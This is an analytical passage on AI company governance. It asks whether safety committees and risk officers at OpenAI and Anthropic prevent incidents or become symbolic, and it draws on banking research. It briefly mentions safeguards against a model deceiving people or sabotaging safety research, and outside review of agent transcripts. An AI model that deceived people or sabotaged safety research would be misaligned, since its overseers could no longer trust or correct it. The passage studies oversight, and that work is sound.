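Both companies already had some of the governance that critics want. OpenAI had a safety committee that could halt a release, and Anthropic had a responsible officer and an outside trust, but none of these prevented the incidents. A committee that meets quarterly would have struggled to act in the six weeks between the first warning at OpenAI and the break-in. It would have had a better chance earlier, if a director had asked which of the company's activities nobody was monitoring. Anthropic admits that its security work in the spring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. An internal auditor could have found the gap by comparing a list of where models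 ran with a list of where the company was monitoring.

Anthropic concedes that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence. A committee could have asked what would happen if one protection failed, though it could not have been expected to find an unknown software flaw.

Cases like these can't show how often governance works, because companies seldom publish a long report about a test that somebody stopped in time.

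### Do committees and officers become paperwork?

The sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. Companies appoint risk officers and form committees partly because regulators, investors and customers want to see them.
2. Outsiders can see that a committee exists, but not whether it ever changes a decision.
3. A committee with real power is more expensive than one without, because it can delay a product.
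4. A company under commercial pressure will therefore tend to choose a committee without much power.
5. The committee reassures people anyway, so they take less care or stop asking for better protection.

If all five are true, requiring more committees will leave the risk unchanged or make it worse.

The first and third are hard to deny. OpenAI says its security work after the break-in caused significant cost and delay, and any committee that can order such work will be unpopular with people trying to launch products.

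The fourth has some support from banking. Ellul and Yerramilli considered the possibility that some banks hire powerless risk managers just to please their regulators. Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite Hines and Peters, who concluded that voluntary risk committees at financial institutions had a largely symbolic effect. But these roles need not be weak. In Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, the share of banks whose risk officer was among the five best-paid executives rose from 11.1% in 1994 to 43.5% in 2009.

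The fifth premise is the most worrying, because it would make having a risk officer in name only worse than having none. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that hiring a chief risk officer led banks to take more risk, measured by their use of derivatives. Pernell and colleagues attribute this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to be careless. An AI company's product team might similarly worry less about a filter because checking it has become the risk officer's job.

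The best reply is to the second premise. Written limits, signatures and committee minutes create a record, and the law can require a company to act in line with it. Outsiders can then compare what the company did with what it promised.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as High risk for hacking, and the group said this classification required extra protections against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

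OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the protections were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed the model could not do. But it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

The Midas Project could point to a specific promise only because OpenAI had published a framework. The dispute also shows how much a company gains from vague wording, since OpenAI could clarify its rule in a document it released with the model. Even a clear breach would prove only that the company had broken its own plan.

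The answer also depends on what outsiders are allowed to examine. Anthropic has given METR, an independent AI evaluator, access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents, for an initial eight weeks. OpenAI gave METR and another group, Redwood Research, about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and arranged conversations with its staff. But it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their remit therefore did not include why a warning in late May never reached the right people, and the public has only OpenAI's account of that.
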